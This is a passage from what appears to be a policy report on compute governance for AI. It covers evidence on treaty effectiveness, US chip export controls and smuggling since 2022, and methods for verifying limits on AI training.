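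More encouragingly for plurilateral agreements, treaties from smaller negotiating forums tended to have larger effects. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to do better than those with hundreds of signatories. The reviewers had announced in their protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, that they would compare agreements among a few states with UN-wide ones, so they did not choose the comparison after seeing the results. They suggest that negotiators weaken a text as they accommodate more countries, much as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued. But small groups also tend to consist of countries that already agreed, and Poirier and Hoffman call the relationship only suggestive.

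Studies that measured a treaty's effect from its signing found the largest changes, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman and Poirier infer that negotiation itself may change governments' behaviour. Selection would produce the same pattern, because a government may sign just as it is changing its policy for other reasons. If negotiation does cause most of the change, a compute treaty's inspections and chip controls might add little, because they would begin only after the treaty took effect.

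### The NPT, with a correction for selection

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* observes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. But one would expect the same record if most members never wanted the bomb. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

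Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compiled that count and tried to account for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains their method. Each observation is a country in a particular year. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty from its observable characteristics, then matched members with non-members that looked similar. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, a reduction of roughly five-sixths.

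Matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has every reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference of this kind would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Recoding a handful of cases can also change a study's findings, because few countries have built nuclear weapons and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended. CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever fully separate the treaty's effect from the reasons for joining it.

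CSIS also describes countries that join under one government and later have leaders who regret it. Those leaders could leave, but expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans and invite sanctions or an attack. A compute treaty could constrain later governments in the same way, as long as the other parties could respond before a forbidden training run finished.

Comparing members with outsiders is also difficult because a treaty can affect both. The NPT led suppliers to restrict sales to countries without safeguards, and it may have reassured some non-members about their neighbours. If so, non-members pursued weapons less than they would have without the treaty, and the comparison understates its effect. This problem would be worse for a chip coalition. If denial worked perfectly, outsiders would train no large models, and a researcher who found the same low rate of training among members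 and outsiders might conclude that the agreement had done nothing.

Even with these doubts, Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is the best statistical evidence that an arms control treaty can restrain its members. Because nearly every country has joined the NPT, the result supports agreements with a narrow subject more than agreements with few members. A pact between the United States and China on dangerous AI models would resemble the NPT more closely if other countries could join.

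### Sanctions that nobody has to impose

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions' poor record of stopping nuclear programmes is misleading because of another selection effect. Since Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made American sanctions credible, governments that depended heavily on the United States have mostly avoided starting programmes. Those that went ahead were isolated regimes with little to lose, so sanctions on them usually failed.

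Suppose the threat of US sanctions deters 15 of 20 governments interested in starting a programme. The other five start programmes anyway, the United States sanctions them, and one gives in. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of one in five, although the policy prevented or ended 16 of the 20 programmes.

Miller tested the argument using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset on American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. His thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), finds that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the sanctions policies began, and that deterrence largely explains the decline in proliferation over time. It adds that a credible threat of sanctions can also stop an existing programme if a dependent government had underestimated the risk. In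 a roundtable on Miller's later book for ISSF, a forum on international security, the reviewer Julia MacDonald found the argument about sanctions convincing.

Deterrence is hard to prove because it consists of programmes that never began. The NPT also gained members in the 1970s, and nuclear suppliers started to coordinate their controls. Many of the countries that depended most on the United States were allies under its protection, so they had less need for a bomb. The before-and-after comparison helps account for these alliances, since some were much older than the sanctions laws, but it cannot isolate the effect of one policy among several that began around the same time.

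If Miller (2019) is right, threatening to withhold chips would work best on countries that rely on American technology and have a lot to lose, such as South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. It would work less well on China, which has its own chip industry and already faces controls. Miller recommends keeping sanctions useful by providing prompt and meaningful relief once a government accepts a bargain, and sometimes by lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons.

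CSIS cites two statistical studies of what happens when exporters do supply nuclear technology. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive help, such as technology for enriching uranium. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that even peaceful nuclear cooperation made weapons programmes more likely. Both results support denying exports, though a government that wants weapons will also try harder to obtain the technology, and neither study measures how many sales a suppliers' club prevented. They suggest that members of a compute agreement should worry about what they sell or give to friendly countries as well as what rivals smuggle.

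### The terms of exit

Almost every treaty gives its members some way out. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), Koremenos reports that 70% of the agreements in her sample have withdrawal provisions, and only 13 have no withdrawal provision, escape clause, or limited duration. An exit clause would therefore be normal in a compute treaty, and its terms would matter more than whether the treaty had one.

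*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied the exit terms of 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental. It found longer notice periods where members had more reason to cheat, since long notice stops a member from profiting by leaving suddenly. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites a related finding from Koremenos's later work. Waiting periods, during which a new member may not give notice, tend to be longer where governments may be tempted to reverse their own commitments. The Montreal Protocol, for example, has a waiting period of four years. A compute treaty would have both problems, so this pattern would favour a waiting period followed by long notice.

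This research describes how governments write treaties, not whether the terms keep states from leaving. The nuclear treaties also fit the pattern poorly. The NPT, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and New START required only three to six months' notice of withdrawal, despite a very strong temptation to cheat. This is probably because governments dislike binding themselves when their survival may be at stake, and they may feel the same about AI.

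Long notice periods for withdrawal do not seem to deter states from signing treaties. In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) examined 619 environmental agreements, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. States were also more likely to sign if they had previously accepted similar exit clauses. Peacock and colleagues attribute this partly to officials' preference for what they know, and expect familiarity to matter most when little is at stake. Familiarity would therefore probably not make states more willing to accept the MIRI draft's requirement that a departing state give up its AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

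Leaving a treaty can also damage a state's later relations with the other members. Averell Schmidt argues that members ratify fewer agreements with a state that has left, based on a study of all treaties registered with the United Nations and of France's withdrawal from a NATO agreement on the legal status of forces. States may leave because relations are already deteriorating, so withdrawal is probably not the whole cause. The damage would be greater for Japan if it left a coalition of allies than for China or the United States if either left a pact between rivals, because rivals have less cooperation to lose.

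### From nuclear programmes to training runs

No government has ever been party to a treaty limit on training compute, so none of these samples includes one. Even if a treaty began tomorrow, researchers could not evaluate it statistically for a long time. Suppose ten states could train the most advanced models, with five inside the treaty and five outside, and the treaty reduced forbidden training as much as Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate that the NPT reduced the pursuit of weapons. A researcher would need about 190 country-years in each group, which would take 38 years to collect, to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level. The real number would be higher, because what a country does one year strongly affects what it does the next.

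The comparison is even less certain because training runs are much faster than nuclear programmes. Penalties that work slowly might have restrained states building nuclear weapons but might not restrain AI developers. Governments also ran the nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies train most advanced models and could violate a limit that their government wanted to keep.

The evidence is therefore more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting success. It moderately supports using real penalties and threatening them before a country has invested heavily, and more weakly supports starting with a few states. It is almost no help in deciding where to set a limit in FLOP. Governments' closest attempt at a compute agreement is withholding AI chips, which they have done only since 2022.

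## Field evidence: chip export controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and other supplier states later adopted some of the same restrictions. These controls are the closest thing to a trial of a plurilateral compute regime. They test only the denial of supply, because the United States set no limit on its own developers and offered China no way to regain access by regulating AI.

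### Chips, tools and people

The 2022 rule applied to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 from performing 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

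Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with the same computing power but slower connections, and then the H800, a similar version of the H100. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* quotes the Commerce Department's later judgement that such chips had "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The department removed connection speed from the rule's criteria in October 2023. In its first year, the rule therefore affected which chips China bought more than how much compute it could buy.

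The revised rule covered many chips that scored 2,400 or more. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It was slow for training, but its plentiful fast memory made it good at running trained models. The table follows the chronology in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) and adds the H200, which the United States began to license in 2026.

| Nvidia chip | Computing score | American policy on sales to China |
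|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Allowed from 2024, restricted in spring 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Licensed case by case from January 2026 |

The controls on chipmaking tools aim to stop Chinese companies from producing advanced chips themselves. They cover tools for making processors at 16 nanometres or finer, and memory chips above similar thresholds. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the rule lists 11 types of equipment useful only for advanced chips, and in effect bans their sale to any Chinese-owned factory. Many other tools can make both old and new chips, so the rule restricts them depending on which plant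 will use them. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC could still buy these tools for a plant making 28-nanometre chips, but not for one making 14-nanometre chips.

According to a summary by Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, the rule also restricts the activities of "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and companies. An American engineer needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if all the factory's machines came from outside the United States.

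### How American law reaches a Taiwanese factory

Most of the chips in question come from Taiwan, where American export law would not normally apply. The United States extends its law to them through foreign direct product rules, which subject a foreign-made item to American controls if it was made with certain American technology. The October 2022 package added three such rules, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Government Issues Sweeping Controls Relating to Semiconductors, Advanced Computing, and China* (2022).

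Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. TSMC's factory in Taiwan uses American machines and the designers probably used American software, so TSMC needs an American licence to ship the finished chip to China. If TSMC shipped the chip without one, the United States could cut off its supply of equipment and spare parts. The United States had used a similar rule against Huawei in 2020.

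Taiwan's government publicly supported enforcement of the 2022 rule. This secured its cooperation without a treaty, which Taiwan could hardly have signed. But this method works only as long as foreign factories depend on American technology, and it gives their owners a reason to reduce that dependence.

### The understanding with Japan and the Netherlands

American officials consulted allies before imposing export controls in October 2022 but acted without them. According to CSIS, they went ahead because Chinese companies expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because the United States wanted to show allies that it would bear the costs it was asking them to bear.

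It was a gamble because Japanese and Dutch companies could have taken over American companies' lost sales. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but as little as a year or two with Japanese or Dutch help. The two countries made over 99% of the world's main lithography machines. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S* reported a similar fear among Japanese and Dutch companies that if they left China, foreign competitors would take their place and eventually erode their technological lead.

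In late January 2023 the three governments reached what some officials preferred to call an "understanding". They published no text, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely. Sources told CSIS that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to stop their companies from filling the gap American toolmakers had left. The Dutch had refused to license extreme-ultraviolet machines for China since 2019, so the new restrictions mattered most for the slightly older deep-ultraviolet ones.

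Each government then wrote its own rules. Japan announced its rules on 31 March 2023, to take effect in July (CSIS, *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*), and the Dutch restrictions on deep-ultraviolet machines began that September. China therefore had nine to eleven months after the American announcement to stock up. A compute agreement that recruited its suppliers one at a time would give its targets the same chance to stockpile.

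### An exemption for countries with equivalent controls

In September 2024 the United States introduced worldwide licence requirements for quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking tools, the technology for a new type of transistor, and metal 3D printing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) also offered allies an exception in return for alignment: if a country adopted equivalent controls on an item, exporters would no longer have to apply for an American licence to send it there. The bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control office, keeps a public table showing which countries qualify for which items.

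Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) calls this "a new plurilateral control regime". The description is fair because countries wrote their own laws and Russia could not block the list as it can in Wassenaar, although the United States alone decides who qualifies. The exception is also the closest existing practice to the conditional access in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. However, it requires a country to control its exports rather than regulate its AI developers, and the rule did not cover finished AI chips.

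In December 2024 the United States used the same incentive more forcefully. It extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking tools, restricted high-bandwidth memory for all of China and added 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations to its blacklist. Countries whose policies matched American ones were exempt from the extended jurisdiction, so an ally could either apply the controls itself or have the United States apply them to its companies.

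### Quotas for most of the world

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, because it regulated chip sales to nearly every country. It was meant to stop China from getting compute through third countries and to keep large data centres in places the United States trusted. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy chips without a licence.
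- Most other countries could buy up to a quota, and more if the United States had approved the data centre that would receive the chips.
- China, Russia, North Korea and other adversaries could expect a refusal.

The rule came closer than any other government measure to a worldwide system for allocating compute. It gave each middle-tier country a basic quota of 790 million points on the computing score through 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the quota equaled about 50,000 H100s, a quarter as many chips as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

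The rule lasted four months. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The tiers were a weakness, since Poland, a NATO ally, was in the middle one while Germany was in the top one, and neither had a say in its placement. American chip and cloud companies also disliked the quotas because they capped sales to willing buyers.

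Egan (2025) writes in *Global Compute and National Security* that the rule showed other countries that the United States was willing and able to control their access to compute. That impression remained after the rule ended. Egan notes that even close allies were calling for AI compute that did not come from the United States.

### The Gulf deals

President Trump began a visit to the Gulf on 13 May 2025, the day his administration announced the end of the Diffusion Rule. During the visit he announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both in the rule's middle tier. Egan reports that the Emirates planned a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and would be able to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That annual figure is ten times what the rule's basic quota allowed over three years. The Saudi agreement included over $80 billion of AI investment between American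 and Saudi companies.

When the governments announced the deals, they had not yet settled the details and security measures, and deliveries began more cautiously. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

Verdier's account of the nuclear regime would predict roughly this pattern, with private deals for countries that want more than the standard terms. It also shows how much a coalition's rules can depend on who leads it. The same two governments went from a quota to a partnership within a week, and the publicly known conditions concerned security and investment rather than the safety of the models they might train.

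### Selling to China again

American policy on chip exports to China became hard to predict. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, which ended legal sales. It reversed the decision in July, and in August it approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds. In December Trump approved H200 sales in return for a 25% share, and the Commerce Department published the licensing rule in January 2026. The H200's computing score is more than three times the 2022 threshold and nearly seven times the H20's.

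The Congressional Research Service notes that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a separate law bars the licensing office from charging fees. However courts rule on the payments, they blur the purpose of the controls, because collecting a quarter of an H200's price does not reduce any security risk from selling the chip to China.

Negotiators also traded the controls for other concessions. In July 2025 the United States dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. Former American officials objected, saying the United States had previously refused to bargain over national security controls in this way. They had reason to worry, because China had learned that it could get chip controls relaxed by restricting mineral exports.

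Beijing then turned down some of the chips on offer. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and China restricted imports of the chip. According to the Congressional Research Service, regulators effectively blacklisted another of Nvidia's chips for China that September. The regulators may have believed the security concerns, wanted to protect Huawei, or hoped to bargain for better chips. Whatever their reasons, low H20 sales after August 2025 are not evidence that American controls were working.

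### The bills in the 2026 defence package

Congress has since tried to make the controls stricter and harder for a president to relax. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 9 December 2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three export-control measures, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from that year's bill.

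For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200, which the United States still licenses case by case. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to verify the location of advanced AI chips and to report credible evidence of diversion. As first introduced, it allowed six months for location checks and postponed more intrusive features until after a study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Critics quoted in that paper argue that major changes to a chip take two or three years, and CSIS fears that foreign buyers will turn to suppliers whose products do not report to the United States.

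The MATCH Act is about allies. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as its sponsors introduced it in April, works as follows:

1. Within 60 days, American agencies list the chipmaking equipment and Chinese factories that the controls should cover.
2. They ask allied supplier countries to adopt matching controls, including a ban on servicing machines already in those factories.
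3. After 150 days, they either certify that every ally has done so or name those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. For the countries they name, the United States claims jurisdiction over the equipment and applies the controls itself.

A country that later complied could get the controls lifted, but the United States would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its own rules. The act would expire after five years. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says Congress has decided that the allies' grace period is over. It adds that a company such as ASML could in theory be fined, have assets seized and lose American technology if it kept servicing the machines.

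The threat is credible because advanced lithography machines contain American parts. The threat would also save time compared with 2023. But it turns an understanding between governments into an order with a deadline, and the Dutch government would have to explain to ASML why it was losing business under a foreign law. China objected too when lawmakers first moved to put the three measures into the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

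### How many chips got through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts work from indictments and press investigations. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, those chips made up 10% of the training capacity and 6% of the inference capacity (for running finished models) that China acquired that year. Estimates of the training share ranged from 1% to 40%, so smuggling could be a minor problem or a serious failure of the controls.

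The newest estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers 2024 and 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the volume each handled, which gave about 700,000. The combined median is close to the higher figure because averaging two lopsided distributions raises the median.

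The main uncertainty is what share of smuggling investigators detect. If 200,000 H100-equivalents from known cases reached China and investigators detect 80% of smuggling, the total is 250,000. If they detect 25%, which is close to Epoch AI's central assumption, the total is 800,000, and at 10% it is 2 million. There are also few known cases, and two of them account for about 90% of the alleged total. Most of the allegations were unproven when Epoch AI published.

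A third estimate, by an analyst at ChinaTalk, has a median of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same two years. The three estimates are fairly close but not independent, because ChinaTalk's starts from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's count of sellers draws on the CNAS model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, although he maintained that the company had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

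Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute would be about a third of China's total but only 3% of the world's. This implies that China held roughly 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and would have held about 6% without the smuggled chips. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow.

Penalties have grown, and Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal exports of chip technology to China. The largest was $252 million for Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, over shipments worth $126 million. Even a fine of twice the value of the goods may not be enough to deter smuggling. If the chance of detection is 25%, the expected fine is half the value of the goods, while Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 50% to 100% above the manufacturer's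 price. Prison sentences and the loss of future supplies add to the deterrent, but mostly for people and companies with something to lose in the United States.

### What the controls did to China's share

The effect of the controls on China's share of AI compute can only be estimated roughly, because no one can observe what China would have bought without them. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China had usually accounted for 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 10%. If China had kept buying a fifth of the total, its share would now be about twice that.

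Not all of that difference is due to the controls. American technology companies greatly increased their spending after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, weeks after the rule. Suppose China starts with 20 units of compute and the rest of the world with 80. If China's stock triples and everyone else's grows sixfold, China's share falls from 20% to 11% (60 of 540 units), even without export controls. China's share by itself is therefore a poor measure of the controls' effect.

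Smuggling is better evidence that the controls restricted supply, because buyers would not pay a large premium for illegal chips if they could get equally good ones legally. Some China specialists quoted in Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) use this argument to dispute the claim that Chinese chips are already comparable. The suspension of H20 sales in spring 2025 comes closest to an experiment. The Financial Times found that over $1 billion in smuggled AI chips reached China between April and July, and grey-market demand appeared to fall when the United States lifted the restriction. But Nvidia's powerful new Blackwell chips were becoming available in the same months, so smuggling would probably have increased even without the suspension.

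Chinese responses also suggest that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Governments do not usually negotiate over restrictions that make no difference, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Beijing has pressed the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its AI chips.

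American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell 38%, from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024. These figures do not show how much advanced chipmaking capacity China lost, because they exclude sales through third countries and Chinese factories could still buy equipment for older chips.

### Did the controls buy time?

The argument that they did rests on Huawei's limited production. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Even if each were as good as an H100, that would be less than half of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were smuggled into China in 2025. Some outside analysts expected Huawei to sell far more, but partly because it had a stockpile of chips made abroad. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips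 from TSMC through front companies. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia in 2026.

A large lead in chips has not meant an equally large lead in models. In spring 2025 the United States had about five times as much AI compute as China by Epoch AI's estimate. Egan cites research showing that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. If total compute alone determined how far behind China was, a fivefold gap would take about 19 months to close:

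log₂(5) × 8 months ≈ 2.3 × 8 ≈ 19 months

DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after OpenAI released o1, a model of about the same ability. Matching an existing model takes fewer resources than building the first one, and Egan notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's work. A Chinese company can also concentrate its chips on one model. The export controls have probably done less to delay the best Chinese models than to limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve. Those limits are useful in military and commercial competition, but less useful for a treaty that relies on denial to keep outsiders below a capability threshold.

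### Did they speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

The opposing argument is that a ban on foreign chips gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. CSIS says Beijing used the earlier controls to justify large investments in domestic companies such as Biren and Moore Threads. It warns that even limited tracking requirements would strengthen the case for Chinese alternatives and lead other countries to question the neutrality of American suppliers. It thinks controls can delay China's AI development but not decisively block it.

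However, China was building up its chip industry long before the 2022 rule. In 2014 it adopted a national policy to make the industry world-leading by 2030, and Egan puts its state chip fund at close to $100 billion. China's fear of dependence also predates the rule, since the United States had restricted Huawei in 2019. The rule probably made private Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have rejected, which is a different effect from persuading the state to pay for factories.

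Restricting Nvidia's best chips increases Chinese demand for Huawei's, while restricting foreign tools and memory makes it harder for Huawei to produce them. American companies argue that selling chips to China would keep it dependent, but Beijing's rejection of the H20 weakens that argument, since a government that wants its companies to use domestic chips can refuse foreign ones. The tool controls therefore look like the more durable part of the policy, but they are also the part that the United States cannot maintain without Japan and the Netherlands.

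### China's own list

China has responded with its own export controls, first on minerals such as gallium and germanium and now on AI. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

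The Chinese commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim of the draft is to prevent misuse. The draft would give China the kind of licensing system that a narrow non-proliferation pact would need. A government can more easily keep a promise to stop the spread of dangerous models if one of its offices already has the power to block transfers. The exemption for public technology is a serious gap for non-proliferation, because a developer that had published a dangerous model could export it freely.

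The list also gives Beijing something to trade. Washington and Beijing exchanged magnets for design software in 2025, and they could exchange AI licences for chips in a deal that might have nothing to do with safety.

### A coalition with one leader

The United States used its leverage to get the essential suppliers to join its chip export controls within a year, without a treaty or a secretariat. No suppliers' club tightened its rules as quickly after Iraq's purchases in the 1980s. The episode supports Belfield's view that a handful of countries can control the supply of AI chips.

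The current arrangement is weak because nothing binds the United States to the policy it asks of other countries. The Netherlands has stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, while the United States has allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, restricted them, allowed them again, and then approved a far better chip in return for a share of the revenue. The Dutch could have vetoed an American sale of a listed item under CoCom, but now they can only complain, or relax their own controls and risk American penalties.

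Congress could supply some of the missing commitment by writing the controls into law, as the AI Overwatch Act would do for at least 18 months. But the president would then be answerable to Congress, not to the allies, and Congress could later change the law. The MATCH Act would punish an ally that weakened its controls on chipmaking tools but would give the ally no remedy if the United States resumed selling the chips those tools make.

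A compute agreement would need at least the no-undercut rule of existing export-control clubs, which would require the United States to consult its partners before approving a sale similar to one they had refused. It would also need published terms on which China could buy chips again. Since 2022 China has regained access to some American technology by withholding minerals, and the United States has reopened some chip sales in return for a share of the sellers' revenue, but none of these exchanges required China to make its AI safer.

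## Technical tests: what inspectors and hardware can verify

Export controls depend on knowing who received a chip, but a limit on training also depends on knowing how the chip was used, which is very hard to tell from outside the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works through how one government could check this in another's data centres. Its basic approach comes from IAEA safeguards. An owner declares its AI chips and how it used them, and a verifier checks that the declarations are true and complete.

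Each promise in an agreement needs different evidence, and some of the tools for collecting it are much further along than others.

| Promise | Evidence that could confirm it | Access the verifier needs | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large undeclared cluster exists | Satellite pictures, chip sales, electricity records, informants | None for satellites; company records for the rest | Working tools for very large sites |
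| Declared chips stay where they are | A registry, spot checks, timed replies from chips | Owners' records and occasional visits | Familiar methods, but no complete registry |
| A training run stayed under a limit | Re-run samples of the training, and a tally of all compute used | Data centres, with code and data in protected form | Small experiments and designs |
| A data centre ran only existing models | Re-run samples of answers, or signed records from the chips | The same | Small experiments and designs |
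| No forbidden research is under way | Whistleblowers, interviews, reviews of code | Researchers and their computers | Established methods, untested on this problem |

### Sales records or access to data centres

A suppliers' club can begin with records its members already hold, such as those of factory output, invoices, customs declarations and cloud companies' bills. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 measures on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Cloud billing records are rated deployable now, while identity checks on cloud customers are rated near-term, mainly because providers would have to coordinate with one another. If a company's records look wrong, its own government can demand the originals or prosecute.

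Computer security normally relies on trusting somebody, perhaps the chip's designer or the cloud company. The United States and China could not check a cap on each other's training runs that way. Baker and colleagues consider a case in which the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user might all be helping their government deceive the verifier. Each country would therefore need its own people or devices inside the other's data centres.

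A cap on how much compute a country owns would be easier to check than a cap on training runs. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier would need only declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared clusters, since it would not matter what the chips were doing. But countries would quarrel over their shares, as they did over the Washington treaty's tonnage limits.

### Searching for undeclared clusters

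Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a cluster becomes too small to find below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. A site that large usually needs cooling towers or big chiller plants, which look out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, an automatic classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, but the result makes physical sense because smaller data centres use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hotels and supermarkets.

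Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. A cluster of 100 H100s uses about as much power as a mid-size business, and there are millions of those. If a program examined the records of two million businesses and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 20,000 innocent sites to visit. The MIRI draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year.

Whether satellites are good enough to detect violations depends on the compute limit. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take 289 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than three days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also limits undeclared clusters to 16 chips, which is 1/625 the size of the smallest clusters satellites can reliably find.

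Sales records can fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government were actively concealing it.

They add that the search would mostly be a problem at the start of an agreement. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, no hidden cluster could grow or replace its worn-out chips. A suppliers' club that kept good production records now would therefore make a later treaty easier to verify, even if the club never inspected a data centre. Smuggling makes a treaty harder to verify, since smuggled chips would be among the hardest to find.

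### Following declared chips

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check random samples of chips, much as Belfield's auditors would, with help from cameras and hard-to-copy identity numbers. Owners of small quantities might be exempt. Chips already in use are harder to include because many lack a complete record of where they have been.

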